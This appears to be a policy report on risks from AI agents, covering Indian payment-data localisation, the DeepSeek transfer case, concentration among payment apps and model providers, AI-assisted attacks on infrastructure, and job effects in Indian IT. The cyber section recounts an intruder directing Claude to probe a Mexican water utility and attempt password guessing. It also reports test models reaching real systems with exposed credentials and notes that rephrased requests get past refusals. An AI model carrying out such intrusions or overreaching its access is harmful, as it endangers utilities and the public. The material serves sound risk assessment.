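The Reserve Bank of India's directive *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) requires payment operators to store all their payment data only in India. This includes everything they collect or carry as part of a payment instruction, such as the names, phone numbers, account details, PINs and transaction amounts listed in a 2019 clarification. A company may process a domestic payment abroad but must delete the foreign copy of the data within a day.

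The directive clearly covers the records that NPCI, the banks and Razorpay create when the user pays for the curry ingredients, but not the request for a recipe, which isn't part of any payment instruction. The receipt is harder to classify. If ChatGPT displays the shop, the amount and the time, OpenAI holds some of the same facts as the bank, but as part of a conversation. The RBI doesn't appear to have published guidance that settles whether that copy must also stay in India.

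UPI Circle's rules come closer to covering the assistant itself. Khaitan & Co gives ChatGPT as an example of software the rules could cover. The firm says the bank and the software it connects must together document where data goes and comply with localisation guidelines. Bar & Bench's *UPI on Internet of Things* lists localisation among the payment providers' duties. Under either account, the duty concerns user and payment data and would be hard to extend to a whole chat history.

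This gap could grow as agents do more. *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that NPCI expects agents eventually to order goods when a sale begins or invest when a price reaches a set level. An instruction to sell shares below a given price reveals a good deal about someone's finances, but the RBI's directive covers payments, and there is no payment until the agent acts.

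### What the data protection law covers

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) is much broader. It covers any digital data about an identifiable person, including a conversation tied to a ChatGPT account, which the payment rule does not cover. The Act also applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in India.

However, that law lets companies send the conversation and other personal data abroad unless the government has restricted transfers to the destination country. Under rules it published in November 2025, the government can also set conditions on making data available to foreign states or bodies they control, and it can require companies it designates as especially significant to keep specified kinds of data in India. It could use the second power to keep conversations with AI assistants in India, but it would first have to designate the companies and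 specify the data.

The Act may do more to limit training. Consent must be specific, and it covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. Delivering groceries doesn't require training a model, so consent to a grocery order would probably not cover training. OpenAI would have to explain that purpose separately and get consent for it. Under the timetable published with the rules, most of these duties apply only from May 2027. Until then, narrower rules from 2011 protect sensitive data such as passwords, financial details and medical records.

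### South Korea and DeepSeek

South Korea has investigated an AI company for sending South Koreans' conversations abroad. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, launched its chatbot there in January 2025. That April, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced that DeepSeek had transferred users' data to companies in China and the United States without getting their consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy.

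The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, a Chinese cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine's services to improve security and the user interface. The commission concluded that sending the prompts was unnecessary, and DeepSeek stopped sending them that month. The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts already transferred and establish a legal basis for sending data overseas. Such a recommendation takes on the force of an order if the company accepts it.

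As in the map's example, a foreign AI company moved citizens' words out of the country without their agreement. But DeepSeek's product was a chatbot that did not act through tools or run on public infrastructure, and the commission did not establish that the Chinese government had read anything. An agent could send more, because it also handles files, emails and orders that the user never typed into a chat.

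Local law also determines what a regulator can object to. The commission could object to the transfers themselves because South Korean law requires a legal basis for them. Under India's 2023 Act, a regulator could object to missing consent or a misleading notice, but sending data to China would be lawful unless the government had restricted it.

### Location, law and training

The map's example combines three questions that can have different answers: where the data is stored, which countries' laws apply to it, and whether it is used to train a model. An Indian company that buys ChatGPT for its staff may be able to store its data in India, an option OpenAI has offered eligible business customers since May 2025. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on that data. But because OpenAI is an American company, the US CLOUD Act (2018) lets American authorities demand data it controls, even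 when that data is stored in India.

In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never give French data to American authorities without France's approval. The same data can also fall under conflicting laws. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue that the EU, the United States and China are developing incompatible rules for AI systems that work across borders, so a company that obeys one government may become liable to another.

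If a company trains a model on conversations stored in Mumbai and then runs the model in Texas, the records can stay in India while much of their value leaves. A storage rule would not prevent this, but a ban on training without consent might. Data stored abroad may never be used for training. Individual ChatGPT users can opt out of training, although this doesn't change where their data is stored.

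### Should India keep the data at home?

The strongest argument for localisation is that it makes enforcement easier. The RBI introduced its rule because it wanted unrestricted access to payment data for supervision, and an inspector can reach a server in Mumbai more easily than one overseas. The RBI has also been able to enforce the rule against large foreign firms. In July 2021 it barred Mastercard from taking on new customers in India for failing to comply, and it lifted the ban about 11 months later. Local storage may also help an investigator reconstruct what an agent did without waiting for a foreign court.

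Localisation costs money, though, because companies have to duplicate equipment and staff. *The Costs of Data Localisation* (Bauer, Lee-Makiyama and colleagues, 2014) estimated that applying it across the whole economy would reduce India's GDP by 0.8 per cent. Their think tank favours free trade and the estimate predates modern AI, so it is better evidence that the cost exists than of how large it is today. Localisation can also make services worse. Card companies, for instance, look for fraud by comparing transactions across countries, which is harder if each country's data must stay separate. A small AI company might not offer its assistant in India, leaving the market to companies that can afford local data centres.

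The most serious objection to localisation is that it may not give India the intended control over its citizens' data. A foreign provider's home government may still be able to demand the data, and the provider's engineers may still be able to read it from abroad. Encryption with keys held only in India would help protect stored records, but a model normally has to process a request in readable form to answer it.

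Payment data is well suited to localisation because it is well defined and a single regulator supervises the companies that hold it. Conversations with AI assistants lack both advantages, so for them India would probably gain more from enforcing limits on training and disclosure than from requiring a local copy, at least while the companies that run the assistants are foreign.

### A few companies at each end of the purchase

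Market concentration is another national risk on the map. A purchase through ChatGPT depends on a model provider and usually on a large payment app, and a few companies dominate each market.

PhonePe, majority-owned by the American retailer Walmart, and Google Pay together handled about 80 per cent of UPI transactions at the end of 2025. Razorpay lists BHIM, INDMoney, Navi and Paytm as supporting Reserve Pay, but not PhonePe or Google Pay. If that remains true, payments by agents could initially shift some business towards smaller apps.

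The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88 per cent of companies' spending on language models through programming interfaces in 2025. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and it surveyed American companies, so India's figure may differ. But the assistants in Razorpay's public demonstrations, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, come from the same three companies. Razorpay's product page also lists an Indian alternative, Indus, from the developer Sarvam.

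Dependence on foreign suppliers can do harm even if they never misuse data. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data and went to court in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services within days. If millions of people paid their bills through one foreign assistant, a similar decision could disrupt household payments across India.

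The Unified Agent Protocol could reduce this risk by letting any approved assistant connect to UPI in the same way. Users might still be reluctant to switch, because a new assistant would not have a record of their usual groceries. Mohanty therefore recommends giving users a legal right to move the information an agent has accumulated about them to another provider.

Market-share limits are harder to apply. NPCI announced in 2020 that no app should handle more than 30 per cent of UPI transactions, but it has repeatedly postponed the deadline for existing apps to comply, most recently to the end of 2026. Enforcing the limit would mean turning away people who are happy with their app, and a limit on AI assistants would have the same problem.

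## Nations: AI agents and attacks on critical infrastructure

Cyber attacks on critical infrastructure are the remaining national risk on the map. There appears to be no public record of an AI agent cutting off a city's power or water. In the closest well-documented attempt, in early 2026, an intruder used commercial AI models against a Mexican water utility and got as far as a login page. Models have since become much better at breaking into simulated company networks, but there is far less evidence on whether they can take control of pumps and turbines.

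### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of government data and civilian records. One victim was the water and drainage utility for metropolitan Monterrey. Gambit Security, which recovered a large collection of material from the attacks, asked the industrial security firm Dragos to help analyse the utility's case. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them attack programs that AI had written.

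The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Anthropic's Claude to gather information about it. Claude did most of the technical work, writing attack programs and revising them when they failed. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish.

During this survey, Claude found a server that passes data between the office computers and the industrial equipment. The intruder had shown no earlier interest in such equipment and little knowledge of it, but Claude identified what the server was for, rated it a valuable target, read the manufacturer's documentation and ran an automated attempt to guess the password. The guesses failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had reached the industrial systems.

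It isn't clear why the intruder gave up, or what they would have done after logging in. Someone mainly stealing data might have copied some sensor readings and left. Still, only one password protected the login page, and a weaker one might have let the intruder in.

Dragos estimates that the AI cut days or weeks of programming to hours, but nobody carried out the same intrusion without AI for comparison. The techniques were already public. Dragos is more concerned that AI could steer intruders who know office networks, who far outnumber those who know industrial equipment, towards targets they would otherwise have overlooked. This is a single case, so it can't show how often that happens.

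Dragos sells software for monitoring industrial networks and recommends monitoring them more closely. But it also plays down the threat, which does not help its sales. It says its investigations have not found AI disrupting infrastructure autonomously, and that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems. Dragos could not link the intruder to any known group, whereas Anthropic blamed a state-sponsored group for the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025.

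### Office computers and physical equipment

A water utility's office network holds its email, bills and staff records. A second network connects its operational technology, the computers that read sensors and control the pumps, valves and chemical dosing. An attacker who breaks into the office network can steal data or lock staff out of their files. To contaminate the water, the attacker would also have to get into the second network, learn what each command does in that plant, and get around the plant's safety limits before an operator noticed and took manual control.

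People have attacked critical infrastructure without AI. In 2000, a man who had worked on the sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used a radio link to release about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and waterways. He already knew the system, and that knowledge is the main thing most intruders lack. In Monterrey, Claude supplied a first piece of it by recognising which server mattered, but an attacker would have needed to know much more to choose which pump to stop and when.

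An intruder can sometimes disrupt infrastructure without reaching the physical equipment, though. In May 2021, criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Hospitals and payment systems are also critical infrastructure, and they run largely on ordinary computers, so a breach of their office networks could be enough to cause national harm.

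### What models can do in simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI has published results for three ranges.

| Range | What it simulates | Deliberately planted route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts (April 2026), and a newer version in 6 of 10 (May) |
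| Cooling Tower | An attack on an industrial control system | Yes | The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts (May 2026) |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network | No | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs (published December 2026) |

Cooling Tower is the test range most relevant to power and water. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack, compared with 32 steps for The Last Ones. No model had completed it before May. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes both early ranges as small and undefended, and the model starts with access to the network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, so its true success rate is very uncertain, anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI does not appear to have published a Cooling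 Tower result for the Astra models, so the most impressive results are for an office network and the industrial result comes from an older model.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, not an energy company as its name suggests. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute did not plant a route for the models to find, so they found their own by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

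*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the true success rate were only 78 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of twelve successes in twelve runs (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Even a 78 per cent success rate would be very high for a network that its builders expected to remain difficult for some time.

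Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.
- The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. They still had no login details.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.

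The lack of defenders matters most for infrastructure. A 15-hour run gives a security team time to spot something odd, and AISI did not test whether the models could avoid attention. Because of the setup error, the result is better evidence of what a model can do once it is inside a network than of how it gets in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the range will test those two stages separately. AISI also considers the results a minimum, because a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human helper could improve them.

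How much the missing safeguards matter depends on the attacker. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This should stop many casual misusers, but a persistent one can rephrase a request and try again. The Monterrey intruder managed to use commercial models, although older ones.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber security, the highest level on its scale. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy gives evidence of the second ability but little evidence of the first, which is closer to what an attacker would need against a power grid.

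Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives better evidence on real systems. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, asked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the grades may not match what is difficult for a model, and the models' failure on the Elite tier is only modestly reassuring.

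Progress has also been faster than AISI estimated. The institute measures the length of security task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, where length is the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). The next two leading models exceeded that trend too. They completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could no longer measure their limits accurately.

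An agent can also attack a real system without anyone intending it to. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, much as the coding agent at PocketOS used a token it had found. Nothing in the account suggests that these systems belonged to a utility. But the map lists only "cyber attacks" under this heading, so an assessor who followed it literally could miss an agent that entered a control system while doing something else.

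### When defenders use the same models

The skills that let a model break into a network can also help the network's owner find weak points before attackers do. AISI tried this on its own research platform. For less than £150, a model found a five-step chain that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

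Software companies are doing the same on a much larger scale. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*, quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that big technology providers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, which runs on much of the world's computing equipment, received more than a thousand fixes in one month. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, links newly discovered flaws in connected devices to continuing weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

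A fix protects nobody until someone installs it, however, and publishing it can show attackers where to look. A utility's exposure to flaws that have a published fix is roughly

exposure = n × (u − a)

where n is the number of flaws, u is how many days the utility takes to install a fix, and a is how many days attackers take to build a working attack. (If u is smaller than a, the exposure is zero.) Suppose that u is 60 and a is 20, so each flaw leaves the utility exposed for 40 days. If AI cuts a to 2 days and nothing else changes, the exposure rises to 58 days. If the utility also uses AI to install fixes within 15 days, it falls to 13. But if AI has meanwhile tripled the number of flaws, the total is 39 days for every flaw there used to be, almost exactly where the utility started.

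These numbers are invented, but they show why a record number of fixes may not be good news for a water company. A utility cannot restart a treatment plant whenever an update arrives, and some industrial equipment is so old that its maker no longer issues updates. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by urging organisations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours. For many control systems, reducing internet exposure is much more realistic than installing fixes that quickly.

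Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues that AI currently favours attackers because defenders cannot use it as freely. An attacker loses little if its agent crashes a server, but a water utility whose agent does so may cut off its customers' supply. The strongest counterargument is that defenders get the best models first. For instance, OpenAI offers the less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security users.

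This head start may be short. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the current gap holds, open models could match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI warns against assuming it will hold, since open models may not reproduce the most recent jumps so quickly.

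Reports of actual attacks are mixed. In early November, experts had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Both can be true if criminals are using AI for attacks they would have attempted anyway. According to the NCSC, these attacks exploited no new weaknesses. Discovering more flaws does not help much against such attacks, because the victims had not dealt with the ones already known.

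The NCSC nevertheless expects worse. In the headline of *Cyber chief*, it warns of AI-powered attacks on UK critical infrastructure within two years. The agency's job includes persuading organisations to spend more on security, but its forecast is compatible with what happened in Monterrey.

### How to tell which side gains more

A fair experiment would run the same attack with AI helping neither side, only the attackers, only the defenders, and both. If attackers succeed more often when both sides have AI than when neither does, AI has helped attack more than defence, at least on that network. AISI's published results cover only attackers with AI against a network with no active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a more useful test, where an attacking agent faces defending agents that can respond.

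For power and water, the experiment should also include physical equipment. NATO's annual Locked Shields exercise would be a suitable setting. In it, 16 teams defend a working power generation system with real industrial controls against live attacks, Computer Weekly reports. Organisers could give AI agents to only some teams, then record how often attackers disrupted each team's power supply and how quickly the team restored it.

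Outside of exercises, the most useful figures would come from utilities. They could report how many intruders entered their office networks, how many then tried to reach the control systems, how long that took, and how many succeeded. If intruders reached the boundary between the two faster but crossed it no more often, defences would be keeping up. Few utilities will want to publish such figures, so a regulator would probably have to collect them in confidence and release the totals.

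## Society: coding agents and the loss of work

The map's example of societal harm is agents that write code so much better and more cheaply than people that they wipe out a service industry within months. The obvious candidate is Indian IT services, whose five largest firms employ more than a million people to build, test and maintain software for clients around the world. Nothing like this has happened so far, and the five firms together had more employees in September 2026 than in March. In the United States, however, employment among young people in occupations exposed to AI has fallen behind that of others their age, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of this gap is due to AI.

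### Jobs at the largest Indian firms

The five firms are Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra. They added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that TCS alone added 13,537. The other four therefore grew by about 2,500 in total, and Wipro shrank.

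The improvement partly reflects comparison with a very bad 2025. That July, TCS announced it would cut 12,000 jobs. Its workforce then fell by 19,755 in three months, to 593,314, according to People Matters. TCS says it released only about 6,000 people, mainly at mid and senior levels, after failing to find them other roles. An IT workers' union accuses it of playing down the redundancies. The Week's *TCS Q2 net up 1.4 pc on wider margins* (2025) puts severance costs at ₹1,135 crore (₹11.35 billion).

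TCS's figure is arithmetically possible. At its current attrition rate of 13.3 per cent a year, about 20,000 people leave in an ordinary quarter, so the company could shrink quickly by not replacing them. The union replies that voluntary departures had been falling. Either way, the numbers don't show how many of the lost jobs AI had taken over.

A year later, three of the largest firms had slightly more staff than before:

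| Firm | Employees, September 2025 | Employees, September 2026 | Change | Revenue growth, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 593,314 | 598,056 | +0.8% | 0.5% |
| Infosys | 331,991 | 332,542 | +0.2% | 1.2% |
| HCLTech | 226,640 | 230,339 | +1.6% | 2.3% |

HCLTech's total is a record, according to IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). The Infosys figures come from EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). TCS has grown for three quarters but still has about 15,000 fewer employees than in June 2025. The revenue figures come from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) and are changes from the previous quarter, excluding exchange-rate effects. Wipro's revenue was flat.

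If agents were replacing staff on a large scale, revenue should grow much faster than headcount. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, expects the five firms' headcount to grow by 3–4 per cent this year and industry revenue by 2–4 per cent. He told Business Standard that the relationship is "largely still linear", but he estimates that this would be the smallest annual increase in staff for a decade. IANS's *Infosys posts flat PAT at Rs 7,823 crore* (2026) reports that Infosys has cut its growth forecast for the year from 1.5–3 per cent to 1–2 per cent.

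Total employment can hold steady while particular kinds of jobs are lost. Neeti Sharma, chief executive of the staffing company TeamLease Digital, says firms are laying off more people with five to 12 years' experience than they replace in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. AI is reducing the routine work in these jobs. Sharma also says hiring for AI, cloud and security roles is growing by about 16 per cent a year, while overall IT hiring has fallen by 3 per cent. A manual tester who loses a job may not have the skills for the new roles.

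New graduates accounted for 60 to 65 per cent of the five firms' net growth. TCS took on about 24,000 of them in six months. Indian IT firms usually bring in graduates between July and December, so this hiring does not necessarily mean that demand has recovered. But it is the reverse of the American pattern, in which young workers have fared worst. One possible reason is that graduates are an Indian firm's cheapest staff, so a firm under pressure to lower its prices has a reason to keep hiring them and let expensive managers go.

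### What the share prices measure

Investors' outlook has been much gloomier than the employment figures. Indian IT shares fell sharply in early February 2026, after Anthropic released new tools for automating office work. Vasu estimated in Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) that the shares were recovering by October but were still down 30 to 40 per cent.

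A share price depends on the profits investors expect for many years ahead, so it can fall a long way before anybody loses a job. A standard simplified formula is

price = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's payout to shareholders, r is the annual return investors require and g is the growth they expect in the payout. If r is 11 per cent and g is 6 per cent, the price is 20 times the payout. If investors lower their growth forecast to 3.5 per cent, it drops to about 13 times the payout, a fall of one-third. In this example, investors still expect the company to grow every year.

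Profits and jobs can also move in different directions. Venu Lambu, chief executive of the IT firm LTM, said in October that competition for traditional large contracts was pushing prices down to a level that becomes "a bit unmanageable". Low prices hurt shareholders even if a contract needs as many people as before. If a firm replaced half its staff with agents and kept its prices, its shares would probably rise. So although the fall in share prices is good evidence that investors fear AI, it is a poor measure of how many jobs AI has eliminated or will eliminate.

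### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and updated a year later, studies firms that use the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

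They ranked occupations by AI exposure, meaning how far language models could take over the tasks involved, and divided them into five groups. They then compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The study's headline figure combines these changes:

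shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19 per cent

There are 19 per cent fewer young workers in exposed occupations than there would be if their numbers had grown as fast as those of other young workers. This does not mean that 19 per cent lost their jobs. The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent.

The gap comes from hiring rates, which diverged between exposed and less exposed occupations after 2022. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell similarly in both. Employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

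Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, but they tested several other explanations. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations made little difference. Interest rates began rising in March 2022 and could have discouraged hiring, but adjusting for sensitivity to them barely changed the result. Young workers' employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth before this adjustment, and 17.8 points lower after it.

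Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation made a bigger difference. The gap fell to 9.1 points, and the evidence for any gap at all became much weaker. Graduates may have struggled in recent years for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is also particularly good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sensibly treat the two figures as a range.

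The sample also differs from the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller gap could have been due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. The results are therefore more convincing for the sectors that employ many programmers than for the whole economy.

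### Studies that find little change

The Budget Lab at Yale University looked for a much broader effect. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, its researchers describe measuring how the mix of occupations in the American workforce changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The share of workers in occupations exposed to AI barely moved, whereas large-scale automation should have reduced it. Unemployed people were also no more likely than before to come from those occupations. The mix was changing slightly faster than when computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's launch. The Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

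For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark on their use of AI chatbots. The surveys, in late 2023 and 2024, covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time.

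The newest American study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), focuses on the people who should be most at risk. It uses a monthly government survey to examine unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Their unemployment rate was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly that summer either.

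### Why the results differ

These studies mostly answer different questions.

| Study | People studied | Compared with | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payroll workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations | Workers of the same age in less exposed occupations | Number employed, and hiring | 19% shortfall by June 2026 |
| Yale Budget Lab | The whole US workforce | Earlier periods of technological change | Mix of occupations | Little sign of disruption |
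| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations | Workers who had not adopted chatbots | Earnings and hours | No significant effect by 2024 |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent US graduates | Older graduates, and young people without degrees | Unemployment | No significant rise in summer 2026 |

Age explains much of the disagreement between the first two studies. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11 per cent fall in employment among those exposed young workers removes at most about 0.6 per cent of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11). The Yale measure could easily miss a change that small. Its researchers say it would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one.

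Employment in an occupation and unemployment also measure different things. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a shop is counted neither as a programmer nor as unemployed. Total employment among the young workers in the ADP sample fell by only 1.9 per cent, because less exposed occupations were growing. This is consistent with many of these workers finding other work, perhaps work they wanted less.

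The Danish results are harder to reconcile with a large effect, but they are older and mostly concern people who already had jobs. They also rely on comparing chatbot users with non-users, which could miss the effect if companies hired fewer junior staff in an occupation whether or not they had adopted chatbots.

A general hiring slump may partly explain why young Americans are struggling to find work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs expects a "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last for another year. Such a market, whatever its cause, is hardest on people looking for their first job. But a general slump does not easily explain why employment grew by 10 per cent among young workers in occupations less exposed to AI. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effect may be appearing as slower hiring.

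AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American occupations, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. None of the studies separates the effect of agents from that of chatbots. The shortfall in the ADP data grew by about 0.5 percentage points a month up to July 2025 and by about 0.4 a month over the next 11 months, so it did not accelerate as companies began using more agents. This is weak evidence against a large additional effect from agents by June 2026, and the data do not cover the more capable models released since.

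### How fast could an IT services industry shrink?

Contracts slow the process down, because a client that has agreed to pay for three more years of software maintenance cannot always stop paying when a better agent appears. Suppose that an industry's contracts all last L years and expire at evenly spaced dates. Each client waits for its contract to expire and then stops paying for the share s of the work that agents can do. After t years, as long as t is no greater than L, the industry has lost

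work lost = s × t / L

Attrition determines how many of the resulting job losses have to be layoffs. At 13 per cent a year, close to the rates at TCS, Infosys and HCLTech, a firm that did not replace leavers would shrink by about 6.5 per cent in six months. The contract lengths and shares of automated work below are assumptions, as is the premise that jobs fall in proportion to work.

| Contract length | Share of work automated | Work lost after six months | Layoffs needed in six months | Work lost in the end |
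|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 50% | 6.3% | None | 50%, after 4 years |
| 2 years | 50% | 12.5% | 6.0% of staff | 50%, after 2 years |
| 4 years | 90% | 11.3% | 4.8% of staff | 90%, after 4 years |
| 1 year | 90% | 45.0% | 38.5% of staff | 90%, after 1 year |

In the first case, firms would lay off few workers but hire almost nobody for four years, which would be a disaster for people hoping to enter the industry. The last case would be a social emergency, but more than half the work would remain after six months. Even if agents could do all of the work, the industry would lose 90 per cent of it in six months only if contracts lasted less than seven months.

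Real firms could shrink faster than this. Many clients can cancel early or order less work, and Indian firms are looking for shorter AI contracts because these are more profitable. A supplier with a fixed-price contract also has a reason to replace its staff immediately and keep the savings until the contract ends, so contracts protect a firm's revenue better than its employees' jobs. Attrition would also prevent fewer layoffs in a slump, because fewer people quit when other firms aren't hiring.

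Higher demand for software could reduce the loss of work. If agents halve the human work needed for each piece of software but lower prices lead clients to order 60 per cent more, the industry loses 20 per cent of its work rather than 50 per cent (0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8).

If TCS repeated its recent loss of 19,755 employees every quarter, it would take about seven years to lose 90 per cent of its June 2025 workforce. Doing so in "a few months" would require cuts more than ten times as fast, but agents are improving quickly, so the past may be a poor guide.

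The labour economist Guy Berger expects AI to change employment over "years and probably decades", with occasional rapid changes in particular roles (Berger 2026, *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*). The map's example is much more plausible for one of those roles, such as manual testing, than for a whole industry. A government that tracked only the industry's total headcount could miss a collapse in one role, especially if firms were also hiring graduates for other work.

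### Trust and the environment

The map also lists the erosion of societal trust. Mohanty expects AI-generated material to outnumber other media soon, and cites a suggestion by Instagram's head that marking real images may become more practical than detecting fake ones. But the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that 40 per cent of people across 48 markets trusted most news most of the time, the same as in the previous two years. That survey cannot isolate the effect of AI, let alone agents, and a person can make a fake photograph without an agent. Agents' main contribution may be to make a few people appear to be many. On Moltbook, each human owner had almost 90 agents on average.

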